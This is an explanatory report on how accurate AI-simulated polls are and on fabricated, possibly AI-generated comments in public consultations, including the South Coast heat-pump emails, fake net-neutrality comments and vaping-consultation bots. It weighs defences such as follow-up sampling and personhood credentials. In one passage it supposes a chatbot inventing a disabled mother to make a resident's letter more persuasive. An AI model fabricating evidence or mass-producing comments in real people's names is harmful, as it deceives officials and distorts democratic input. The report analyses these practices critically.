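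A single overall correction to a model's estimates depends on the model making similar errors for each group. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one to a fine-tuned model's calorie estimates, the error fell from 14% to 9% for men but rose from 5% to 7% for women.

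## How well simulated polls match real ones

Researchers can test a simulated poll by asking a question that real people have already answered and comparing the results, but the human results may be in the model's training data. Developers train language models on news articles and encyclopaedias, which report elections and polls, so a model that gives the right figures for a past election may be reproducing published results, whatever persona the prompt describes.

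StatSocial, a company that sells simulated surveys, says in its brochure *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* (2026) that its digital twins came within 0.7 points of both candidates' shares of the 2024 popular vote. A model trained on news published after the election could match the result as closely without using digital twins.

### Recalling a poll or simulating one

A model's memory of past polls can help even when the exact result is new. Pollsters often measure presidential approval, which usually changes slowly. Suppose approval was 41% in the last poll in the model's training data and is 39% on the day of the test. Repeating the old figure gives an error of 2 points without simulating anybody. This accuracy is legitimate, since a customer asking about approval would get the same benefit. But nobody has polled the city on its car ban before, so a small error on presidential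 approval is a poor guide to the error on the ban.

The accuracy of simulated polls in Verasight's tests varied by question. Morris and colleagues came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Errors also varied in Verasight's older tests. They ranged from 4 to 23 points in Morris (2025), *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, and Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* gives an error of about 4 points for Trump's approval but 11.3 for immigration. Newer models weren't reliably more accurate.

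Memorized poll results would produce this pattern, but so would sound inference. Opinions of Trump follow party closely, so a model given a persona's party can predict the likely answer even if its training data contained no polls. A test on old questions can't separate the two explanations. Separating them requires a poll result that doesn't exist yet when the model makes its prediction, or one that nobody has published.

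### Fourteen Senate races

The US midterm elections of November 2026 provided such a test. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns describe simulated polls of 14 competitive Senate races, which they froze five weeks before election day. They also generated answers to several questions from a large academic survey whose results were still unpublished.

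For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million combinations of traits. It had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election result and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. For comparison, Verasight used averages of real polls from the same day.

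| | Simulated polls | Averages of real polls |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

These errors are in the margin between the two main candidates, so they are twice as large as the errors in each candidate's share of the two-party vote. If a poll has a race tied at 50% each and the Democrat wins by 54% to 46%, the margin is off by 8 points and each share by 4. The simulated polls were therefore off by about 4.2 points on each share, and the real polling averages were off by about 3.2. By the standard-error formula, random samples of about 145 voters per state would have errors as large as those of the simulated polls, although Verasight simulated 1,000 voters per state. Random samples of about 244 would have errors as large as those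 of the real averages.

Some of the error in both columns probably comes from voters who decided in the last five weeks. Polls taken just before the election can do better, though not all did. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters' final surveys in six close Senate races. The New York Times and Siena missed the margin by an average of 2.10 points, while Emerson missed by 7.15 in the four races where it had a final poll. These are mean absolute errors, so they aren't directly comparable with Verasight's figures, but accuracy clearly varied a lot between human pollsters.

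Fourteen races provide less evidence than fourteen independent tests would, because the same national swing affected all of them. A method that underestimates the Democrats in Ohio is likely to underestimate them in Iowa too. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that pre-election polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage, and every miss of more than 5 points in Stevenson's comparison was in the same direction.

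The average lean, the error that all the races shared, can be separated from the rest as bias is from noise. For the simulated polls, this gives 8.3² = 5.7² (lean) + 6.0² (rest), and for the real averages, 6.4² = 3.8² (lean) + 5.1² (rest). Without the lean, the gap between the two methods shrinks from 1.9 points to about 0.9. The lean accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference in squared error, and for that part the 14 races count as only one observation, the 2026 election year.

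The lean could look better or worse in another year. If the Democrats' margin had been 5 points lower in every state and both sets of forecasts had stayed the same, the simulated polls would have been 0.7 points too Republican and the real averages 1.2 points too Democratic. Their total errors would have been about 6.1 and 5.3 points, so the real polls would still have been more accurate, but by less than half as much as they actually were.

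The number of winners called correctly adds very little evidence. Nine and ten correct calls differ by one race, and someone tossing a coin for each race would get at least nine right about one time in five.

The test is therefore good evidence that this simulated poll didn't beat ordinary polling, but it gives only a rough idea of how much worse the simulation usually does. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. That interest had limited room to affect the comparison, because Verasight finalized its forecasts before the election and couldn't influence the results. But Verasight also built the simulation, and a company that sells simulated polls might have built a better one.

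Elections may also make the method look more accurate than it would be on other questions. Verasight calls them "arguably a best-case scenario", and its personas started from the correct 2024 result, so GPT-6-sol was given much of the answer in advance. The largest errors were among young voters, independents who leaned towards neither party and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Past votes and party are poor predictors for these groups, and they may also be poor predictors of support for a car ban.

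### A forecast that leaned the other way

In *Polling Without People*, political scientists Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) made a different kind of simulated poll for the same midterms. They gave their personas biographies and memories of important events, and exposed some to news. They based the design on research into how people answer survey questions, and had each persona reason in several stages before answering whether it would vote and for whom. Then they fitted a statistical model to the answers and weighted its predictions to match the population, to produce national and district estimates for the House of Representatives.

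The result was a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with an average of 8.7 in real polls. Personas with only demographic traits had been less favourable to the Democrats, so the added detail moved the estimate towards the polling average but overshot it by 10 points.

Jonaitis and colleagues describe this as a persistent leftward bias, but the polling average itself probably put the Democrats' lead too low. According to Verasight, polling averages missed the House popular vote by more than 4 points, and Keeter's analysis suggests that they understated the Democrats. If the average stayed near 8.7 points and the miss refers to the margin, the true lead was about 13 points or more. The personas would then have been less than 6 points too high and the polls more than 4 points too low. Measuring the simulation against the polling average therefore made its error look about twice as large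 as it probably was.

In the same election, Verasight's personas were too Republican and those of Jonaitis and colleagues were too Democratic. So there doesn't seem to be a single political lean that users could correct for in every simulated poll. How the operator builds the personas matters at least as much as any such lean. Verasight tied its personas to an election that Trump had won, whereas Jonaitis and colleagues added news and memories. They randomly assigned some personas to form a judgement from news and others to rely on what they could retrieve without it. The news group was more Democratic, but the difference was very uncertain.

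### Differences between groups: too large or too small?

Pew Research Center tested digital twins on a wider range of questions. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) compared the answers of AI-generated respondents with the results of high-quality polls. The simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. Pew isn't neutral either, since it surveys real people and believes that talking to the public is essential to measuring its opinion, but it doesn't sell a competing product as Verasight does.

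Pew and Verasight appear to contradict each other on subgroups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the Pew study, describes simulated respondents who exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In Verasight's Senate test, the simulated voters mostly got the direction of a divide right compared with the CNN Voter Poll, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated its size.

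Simulated differences between groups can correlate highly with real ones even when every simulated difference is too small. If three real gaps are 10, 20 and 30 points and a simulation gives 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is a perfect 1, although each simulated gap is half its true size.

The way the operator asks for answers probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose drivers make up 60% of the city's residents, and 70% of drivers oppose the car ban, compared with 40% of other residents. Real opposition is then 58% overall, with a 30-point gap between the groups.

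| | Drivers opposed | Others opposed | Gap | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 58% |
| Each persona gives its most likely answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 60% |
| Each persona gives cautious probabilities | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 54% |

Pew's nearly universal answers look like the result of taking each persona's most likely answer. Asking for probabilities avoids that problem, but the model's estimates for every group can then be too close to an even split. Verasight asks for probabilities, and Morris and colleagues had already found that this bias caused errors of 10.4 to 13.8 points for groups defined by party.

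The two studies also differ in scope. Verasight asked about a vote between two candidates, which depends mostly on party, while Pew covered many more subjects. Even so, someone who read only Pew's finding and shrank the gaps in every simulated poll would make Verasight's estimates worse.

The table also shows that a nearly correct total can hide large errors within groups. When each persona gives its most likely answer, the city's total is off by only 2 points, because errors of 30 points in opposition among drivers and 40 among everyone else happen to cancel. A council that used such a poll to decide whether drivers needed an exemption would be badly misled, even though the method had passed a test on the total.

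In a question-and-answer article from May 2026, Pew Research Center warned that AI estimates represent Republicans less well, stereotype groups and understate disagreement within them. A simulated poll can easily make groups look too different from each other, by stereotyping them, while also making the members of each group look too similar, by understating their disagreement.

### People are less consistent than their simulations

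A simulated poll can get the percentage right for every question and still be wrong about how many people hold each combination of opinions. Suppose 40% of residents support a car ban and 40% support higher parking fees, and the simulation matches both figures. Among real supporters of the ban, 55% also want higher fees, compared with 95% of simulated supporters. This means 18% of all residents want the ban without higher fees, but only 2% of the personas do. A councillor considering that option as a compromise would wrongly conclude from the simulation that almost nobody wants it.

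Political scientists use the term "constraint" for how strongly people's answers to different questions go together. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, measured it in 28 language models. They gave the models personas with demographic traits and used 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American study.

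One of their measures is the share of all variation in the answers that a single dimension, such as a line from left to right, can account for. With two questions whose answers have a correlation of *r*, that share is

(1 + *r*)/2.

In the example of the ban and the fees, the correlation is 0.25 among real residents and 0.92 among the personas. One dimension therefore accounts for 63% of the variation in the residents' answers but 96% in the personas'. The same method applies to 52 questions, using the whole table of correlations.

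The other measure uses the determinant of that table. With two questions, this is 1 − *r*², which is 1 if the answers are unrelated and 0 if one answer completely determines the other. Here it would be 0.94 for the residents and 0.16 for the personas. The determinant reflects every relationship between the questions, so it can detect excess consistency that doesn't lie along one main dimension.

Across the models, the personas' beliefs were substantially more constrained than people's. The personas put too much weight on the main dimension and lacked some of the smaller patterns that cut across it. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for the personas' traits, constraint fell much further in the models than among people. The models therefore seem to derive a person's opinions largely from a few demographic facts, but real people who share those facts combine their views in many ways.

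This also makes simulated respondents risky for research into why people hold a view. An analyst might find that opinion on parking fees predicts opinion on the ban almost perfectly and recommend changing the fees to win support, even though the relationship could exist mostly in the model.

### What more personal detail doesn't fix

Digital twins should do better, because each twin's prompt contains far more than demographic facts. Peng and colleagues, whose twins had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the people they represented, gave a later version of their work the title *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). It describes five distortions:

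- **Insufficient individuation:** the twins of different people give answers that are too similar.
- **Stereotyping:** a twin's answers follow from the person's background more closely than the person's own answers do.
- **Representation bias:** the twins match some kinds of people better than others.
- **Ideological bias:** the answers lean towards particular political or social views.
- **Hyper-rationality:** the twins know more and reason more carefully than the people they represent.

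Digital twins were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, whose voices are already easier to hear. They were also less accurate on political questions than on questions about personality and social life, which makes them less useful for polling.

Hyper-rationality is a problem even when a twin takes the same side as the resident it simulates. Many residents will have heard of the car ban only from a headline, and some will answer a pollster without having thought about it at all. A twin may instead give a considered answer that weighs air quality against deliveries. A poll is supposed to measure what the resident thinks now, while the twin's answer might be a good guide to what the resident would think after an evening of discussion.

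Rare answers can disappear altogether from simulated polls. For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Verasight interviewed 2,000 American adults and had GPT-5.2 answer using written descriptions of the same people. Some questions let respondents choose several options from a list. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* highlights options that more than 5% of the people chose but fewer than 1% of the simulated respondents did.

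A simulated poll can underestimate support for an option even if the model has no prejudice against it. Suppose 8% of residents in every group would choose "access for disabled people" from a list of concerns about the ban. If the model selects only what each persona is more likely than not to choose, no persona selects access, and the simulated result is 0%. The average error across the list might still be small.

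### Changing the prompt or the model

In an early test of ChatGPT, *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo personas based on real participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and had it rate each persona's feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human averages, but ratings varied too little between personas, and the relationships between traits and ratings often differed from those in the real data.

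Small changes in the wording of the prompt also changed the ratings, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the size of those errors is mostly of historical interest, but the digital twins show that the lack of variation persists in newer models.

Trends are still hard to measure with simulated polls. Suppose a simulated poll puts support for the car ban at 45% in March and 52% in June. The increase could reflect news that the model received, a change in the prompt or an update to the model, and readers can't tell which from the percentages alone. An operator can reduce the problem by keeping the model version and prompt the same, or by rerunning the March questions on the new version. If the new version also gives 52% for March, the update explains the increase.

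A single run gives little indication of how stable an estimate is. The operator can repeat the poll with several reasonable wordings and publish the range. If support for the ban ranges from 38% to 51% across those wordings, a headline figure of 44% is much less useful than it looks. But a narrow range wouldn't prove the estimate is right, since every version of the prompt may share the same bias.

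### The case for simulated polls

Simulated polls are quick and cheap, and they have produced some good results. An error of about 2 points on presidential approval is small enough for many purposes, and a company that wants a rough figure between two real polls may not care whether the figure came from simulation or the model's memory. But it is hard to know which questions the method can handle without paying for a human poll to check.

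In Gong, Sanders and Schneier's work, the errors from asking a model directly for a group's percentages were smaller on the whole and varied more predictably between groups and questions. An operator could use that pattern to help decide when to trust an estimate. The operator would still have to learn the pattern from real answers, and it might not hold for a question unlike any in the comparison.

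Simulated respondents have also done well outside the United States. In *Emulating Public Opinion* (2025), González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas compared simulated answers with those from a probability survey in Chile. On questions about trust, the models matched more than 90% of the answers, although accuracy varied considerably between questions.

A model can match most people's individual answers and still get the overall percentage wrong. Suppose 85% of people distrust a political party. A model that predicts distrust for every persona will match 85% of the individual answers, but its overall estimate of 100% will be 15 points too high. Another model could match fewer individual answers and get the percentage exactly right, if its errors in each direction cancelled out.

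The most favourable figure comes from StatSocial, which sells the digital twins it tested. Its *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* gives a mean absolute error of 3.3 points for the twins, compared with 5 to 6 points for traditional opt-in panels. StatSocial builds each twin from the recorded behaviour of a real person in its database, instead of from population averages. It tested the twins against published results from organisations such as Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, in 28 topic categories.

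This claim may well be true of the questions StatSocial used, and it is similar to what Verasight found on frequently polled subjects. But the benchmarks were public, so the model behind the twins could have been trained on some of them, and the average doesn't measure how well the twins would do on a question nobody has asked before.

The average error also depends on how many possible answers a question has. If the true split on a two-answer question is 70% to 30%, guessing 50% for each is off by 20 points on both. On a five-answer question with true shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, guessing 20% for each gives an average error of only 6 points. A simulation can therefore get a small average error without much skill when many of the test questions have long lists of answers, so a fair comparison with opt-in panels has to use exactly the same questions for both.

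StatSocial could largely settle the matter by submitting predictions for a list of questions before Pew or Gallup publishes the answers, then reporting every error. Verasight's Senate test came close to this for one kind of question. No comparable test seems to exist for local policies like the car ban. Simulated polls would save the most money there, and their users would have the fewest other figures to check them against.

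The errors below are only roughly comparable, because the tests used different measures and some used another poll as the benchmark.

| Type of question | Test | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of Donald Trump | Morris and colleagues | Real poll | Error of 2.1 points |
| Party support for Congress | Morris and colleagues | Real poll | Error of 1.8 points |
| Newer or less prominent questions | Morris and colleagues | Real polls | Errors of up to 12.8 points |
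| Immigration | Verasight | Human survey | Error of 11.3 points |
| Margins in 14 Senate races | Verasight | Preliminary election results | Root-mean-square error of 8.3 points |
| National margin for the House | Jonaitis and colleagues | Polling average | Difference of 10 points |
| Questions in 28 topic categories | StatSocial | Published surveys and statistics | Mean absolute error of 3.3 points, by the company's own account |
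| Trust in Chile | González-Bustamante and colleagues | Probability survey | More than 90% of answers matched |
| Individual answers in 19 studies | *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* | The same people's answers | Average correlation of about 0.2 |

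## Fabricated comments in public consultations

When nobody has polled residents about a local policy, a council or regulator often relies on a consultation, usually taking comments by email or online form. Unless officials check who wrote each comment, a campaign can send thousands in other people's names without their knowledge.

### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules to encourage a switch from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. As Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, heat pumps were to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 per gas appliance. Residents could still have bought gas heaters. The agency estimated that the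 rules would save about 2,500 lives.

The agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. It usually gets fewer than ten comments on an item. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said it had contacted more than half a million people from its database, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules seven to five.

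Staff had doubts about the emails. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and several that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The agency said so few confirmations "did not allow us to draw a definitive conclusion" about the whole batch.

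CiviClick denies sending any email without consent, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article. Clevinger also denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. No published evidence shows how many of the 20,000 emails were AI-generated, if any, although headlines and politicians have described all of them that way.

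In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. The following month, 22 state and local officials made a similar request to the attorney general and four district attorneys, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and none seems to have been announced since.

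It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". But Klink sells campaigns like this one, and the board also faced other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

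### What three denials out of five can prove

Five replies, three of them denials, are far too few to show that 60% of the emails were false. If the five were a random draw from all the senders, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. A draw of five would include three or more false emails about one time in forty if 15% of all the emails were false, and three or fewer about as rarely if 95% were.

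The five who replied weren't a random sample either, because the other 167 people chose not to reply or never saw the question. Someone who had never written to the agency might have been alarmed enough to answer, or might have taken the query for spam. If 20% of the emails were false, and the people whose names the campaign had misused were six times as likely to reply as genuine senders, 60% of replies would be denials. The same would be true if 90% of the emails were false and genuine senders were six times as likely to reply.

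Writing to all 20,000 wouldn't have solved this. At the same response rate, the agency would have received about 580 replies, giving a margin of error of 4 points, but it would still have known nothing about the 97% who didn't reply.

A smaller sample in which nearly everyone answered would have been much better. The agency could have drawn 400 emails at random and pursued each sender by phone, letter and home visit. If 380 senders answered and 190 of them denied writing, between 47.5% and 52.5% of the sampled emails would be false, whatever the other 20 would have said. Sampling error would add about 5 points of uncertainty in each direction. A hundred senders would have been enough to learn whether false emails were rare or common. CiviClick's records of who agreed to what could also help, and a prosecutor could probably demand them.

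Other denials make forgetfulness a less likely explanation for the three. A Sierra Club campaigner reached four more people on the South Coast list, and all four said they hadn't sent anything. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that arrived through a campaign by another firm, Speak4. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails from a CiviClick campaign supporting a gas pipeline and found that the constituents hadn't sent them. But people looking for denials found most of these cases, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common false emails are.

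Even with an exact rate of false emails, the board wouldn't have known what residents wanted. If half the emails were false, the 10,000 genuine ones would still be over a thousand times the usual number of comments, but they would come from only one resident in 1,700.

### Mass fabrication without generative AI

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, received 22 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Around 18 million were later found to be fake, according to QOSHE's repost. One college student was responsible for millions of them, and half a million came from Russian email addresses. After an investigation, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, fined several "lead generators", companies that collect people's details for marketing. Together they had submitted comments in the names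 of millions of real people. The comments were submitted five years before ChatGPT was released, so people can fabricate comments on this scale without generative AI.

A British consultation on smoking and vaping in late 2023 shows how much fabricated responses can change a result. Officials rejected 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as the work of bots, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore later studied the case, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) summarises their results. After the bots were excluded, 79.6% of respondents supported restrictions on disposable vapes, but 81.3% would have appeared to oppose them if the bots had been counted. The contamination formula gives the same reversal when three quarters of the responses are fake and nearly all take one side.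 The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls the findings the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference in a formal public health consultation.

These bots were crude. Almost all answered only three questions and left every text box empty. Officials looked for responses that nobody could have entered by hand, and found many duplicates arriving rapidly from a few internet addresses. A language model that went through every page and wrote a different paragraph each time would be much harder to catch this way.

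The health department hasn't disclosed its exact method and refused to release the metadata, so Maani and Gilmore couldn't check its count. They also couldn't identify who sent the responses. The Guardian attributed the responses to AI, but Maani and Gilmore don't, and a simple script can tick the same boxes 90,000 times without AI.

The corrected figure of 79.6% still isn't a measure of public opinion. People aged 75 or over, for example, made up 2.4% of the individuals who responded but 8.7% of the population.

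### Reasons and volume

Formally, officials hold a consultation to gather reasons, not to count votes. They want to learn what they have missed, such as a cost, a legal problem or a group that the proposal would harm. California's Administrative Procedure Act, for instance, has state agencies accept "statements, arguments, or contentions" from interested people, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026).

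A plumber who explains that some older flats would need rewiring before a heat pump could run gives a regulator information it can act on. The regulator learns nothing more from another 20,000 emails making the same point. The British bots gave no reasons, so by this standard they contributed nothing.

The number of comments still sways boards, sometimes for good reasons. Members of the South Coast board are elected or appointed politicians and officials, and they can take a large number of letters as a warning that a rule will be hard to defend or enforce. Letters also used to take effort to write, which showed how much people cared. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, makes this point in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* and asks how officials can know what matters to the public once writing takes no effort.

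If a letter takes 20 minutes to write, 20,000 letters represent about 6,700 hours of residents' time. If a platform reduces the work to a ten-second click, they represent about 56 hours. The board would receive just as many letters but have much weaker evidence of how strongly people felt, even if every sender was real.

Surprise probably matters too. Klink said the agency's staff "are not used to getting tens of thousands of emails", and a board that got that many every month would presumably be less impressed.

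### What reworded copies do to a count of themes

AI tools that sort comments by theme can turn a flood of emails into a misleading percentage. In the earlier car-ban consultation, 70 of 100 residents supported the ban, 25 opposed it because of deliveries and 5 asked for an exemption for disabled people. Now suppose a campaign sends 900 more emails, all opposing the ban because of deliveries, and a language model words each one differently. The result depends on how the council treats them:

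| Treatment of the 900 emails | Support | Oppose because of deliveries | Ask for an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every email | 7% | 92.5% | 0.5% |
| Count only the 20% that follow-up suggests are genuine | 25% | 73% | 2% |
| Count the whole campaign as one comment | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Report the campaign separately | 70% | 25% | 5% |

A tool could label every email correctly and still report 92.5% opposition, because labelling doesn't check whether a real person sent the email. Consult's good agreement with human reviewers on what comments are about therefore doesn't protect against fabricated ones.

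The campaign can also keep the exemption off the list of themes. If officials draw up the list from a random sample of 150 of the 1,000 emails, there is a 44% chance that the sample contains none of the five requests for it. Without the campaign, officials could have read all 100 original comments instead of sampling.

A more careful campaign would vary the reasons as well as the wording. Some emails might mention late plumbers, while others might mention lost customers or visits to elderly relatives. The tool would then list several concerns, each with hundreds of supporters, and the opposition would look broad as well as large.

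Grouping emails by campaign limits the damage and is fairly easy with form letters. In an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns, leaving 2,444 others to read. Researchers matched individual submissions to an Australian vaping consultation against a campaign's template and found its text in 26% of them, as Davey (2023) reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*.

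Reworded emails have less text in common, so officials need other evidence, such as the server that sent them, the time they arrived or an unusual sequence of arguments. South Coast staff looked at language patterns and metadata. As on social media, officials using these methods can mistake genuine agreement for a campaign.

Counting the campaign as one comment also discards the views of its genuine senders. In the example, there may be 180 of them, more than the number of people who wrote individually. Instead of choosing a single percentage, the council can report that 100 people wrote individually, most of them in favour of the ban, and that one campaign sent 900 emails against it, of which perhaps a fifth were genuine.

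### Checks and the people they exclude

Agencies can check commenters before accepting a comment, or investigate afterwards.

| Defence | What it can stop or reveal | What it misses | Who may be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation email | Use of a real person's email address without consent | Mailboxes that the campaign controls | People without email, or who miss the message |
| Identity check | Invented people and most impersonation | Real people whom a hidden sponsor recruits | People without documents, or who fear being named |
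| Personhood credential | One operator posing as many people | Credentials that people lend or sell | People who can't obtain or use one |
| Sampled follow-up | The approximate share of false comments | False comments outside the sample | Almost nobody |
| Sponsor disclosure | The interests behind a campaign | Sponsors who lie or use intermediaries | Almost nobody |

An agency can send a confirmation email with a link that the sender must click before the comment counts. This is cheap, and it might have alerted the three people in the South Coast case before the board voted, if the comments gave their real email addresses. It does little against an operator who can create thousands of mailboxes and click the links automatically.

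Identity checks are stronger and can also show whether a commenter lives in the area. But tenants may not want to criticise a landlord under their own names, and some residents have no suitable documents. Kelly Hickler, a planner who helped write a guide to online and in-person commenting, told Planning Magazine that fear of data leaks can discourage people, and suggested asking only for a small detail, such as a ZIP code. Asking for a ZIP code stops few determined fakers, because a marketing list may well include one for every person on it. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested validating people first and then letting them comment anonymously.

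A personhood credential is a way to do this with cryptography. It proves that someone is a distinct human without revealing which one:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks each person once and gives them a single digital credential.
2. When the person comments, their phone or computer uses the credential to create a pseudonym for that consultation, with a mathematical proof that a valid credential lies behind it.
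3. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym in one consultation, so the council can recognise a second comment from the same person.
4. It produces a different pseudonym in every other consultation, so officials can't use the pseudonyms to follow the person from one to the next.

The council would learn that 1,000 comments came from 1,000 credentials, but not the holders' names. It wouldn't learn whether the holders live in the city unless the credential also proved residence, and a campaign could still pay people to lend their credentials. If many agencies required the same credential, anyone the issuer wrongly turned away couldn't take part in any of those agencies' consultations.

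Following up with a random sample of commenters doesn't restrict who can comment. The agency needs working contact details and enough staff to pursue people who don't answer, which is where the South Coast check failed. Supporters of the rules built a website, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, where residents can search the submitted comments for their names. The site may find more victims, but people who search for themselves aren't a random sample.

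Sponsor disclosure addresses a different deception, in which the senders are real but the organiser is hidden. The British vaping consultation required everyone to declare links to the tobacco industry but didn't ask directly about links to the vaping industry. The government summarised the views of the 307 respondents who declared tobacco links but disregarded those views when deciding its policy. In Australia, the vape users who copied the industry's template bypassed the declaration requirement. It would make more sense to require disclosure from the firm that organises the emails. Klink didn't answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about who paid for the South Coast campaign.

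Azzurra Moores of the British think tank Demos has argued that every barrier to bots is also a barrier to real people. This is true of identity checks, but much less true of follow-up and sponsor disclosure. How much checking an agency needs also depends on how it uses the comments. A good argument is useful whoever sends it, as long as officials verify the facts. An agency could therefore accept comments from anyone and reserve stricter checks for totals it wants to publish.

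### When AI helps a resident write

Banning AI-written comments would shut out people who benefit from the help. The California committee noted that AI can help people draft comments and prepare testimony, and that this may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. A resident who struggles with written English could describe a problem to a chatbot and send the council a clear letter. CiviClick says its tools similarly ask people how a proposal would affect them and tailor an email to their answers. Such an email could contain information that a form letter would leave out.

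A British service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object and writes objection letters. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their own estimate, hundreds of hours navigating the planning system. It could help residents who can't afford professional advice, and a valid objection deserves an answer even if software found it. But a service that only writes objections could make residents seem more opposed to new housing than they are.

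The sender's approval of a comment and the comment's truth matter more than whether AI wrote it. If a resident tells a chatbot that the number 12 bus has no wheelchair ramp, and the chatbot turns this into a polished page, the council learns that the ramp is missing. But if the chatbot invents a disabled mother to make the letter more moving, the council receives false evidence, even if the resident approved the text.

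California has adopted a roughly similar law. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) gives the text that the governor approved on 30 September 2026. The law prohibits knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, provided they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would. The committee had proposed both provisions in June, when Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, arguing that it would create barriers to participation and do little about fraud.

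The new prohibition wouldn't cover someone who forged 20,000 emails from an ordinary template, although other laws might. If CiviClick is right that it used no AI in the South Coast campaign, the prohibition wouldn't have applied there even if every email had been false.

The law also allows agencies to use the detection tools that California requires large AI companies to provide. According to the committee, these tools cover images, audio and video, but most comments are text. Even a reliable detector of AI-written text wouldn't reliably identify fabricated comments, because it would flag the honest letter about the bus ramp and miss a forged one that a person had typed.

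## AI in democratic input, and simulated publics as substitutes

In an ordinary consultation, residents write to officials separately. Other democratic input processes let them respond to each other's ideas, and AI can turn their votes into a map of opinion or draft a statement that most of them accept. AI can also replace the participants by simulating what they would say.

### How Polis maps opinion

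Polis is open-source software for online conversations in which people vote on short statements. Taiwan used it in a well-known consultation on regulating Uber, and a German political movement used it to ask more than 33,000 people what it should stand for. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and parts of the software's code. A conversation about the car ban would work like this:

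1. The council writes some opening statements (the median in Gelauff's data was 23), such as "Delivery vans should be allowed in before 10 am."
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to a statement, but they can submit new ones, which the council may reject.
3. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It estimates the missing votes, because few people vote on everything.
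4. It turns the table into a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike appear close together.
5. It divides the people on the map into two to five groups.
6. It picks out the statements that are typical of each group and those that bridge the groups.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a bridging statement as one with a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. These statements are useful to a council looking for a compromise, since an idea can have majority support overall even when one group rejects it.

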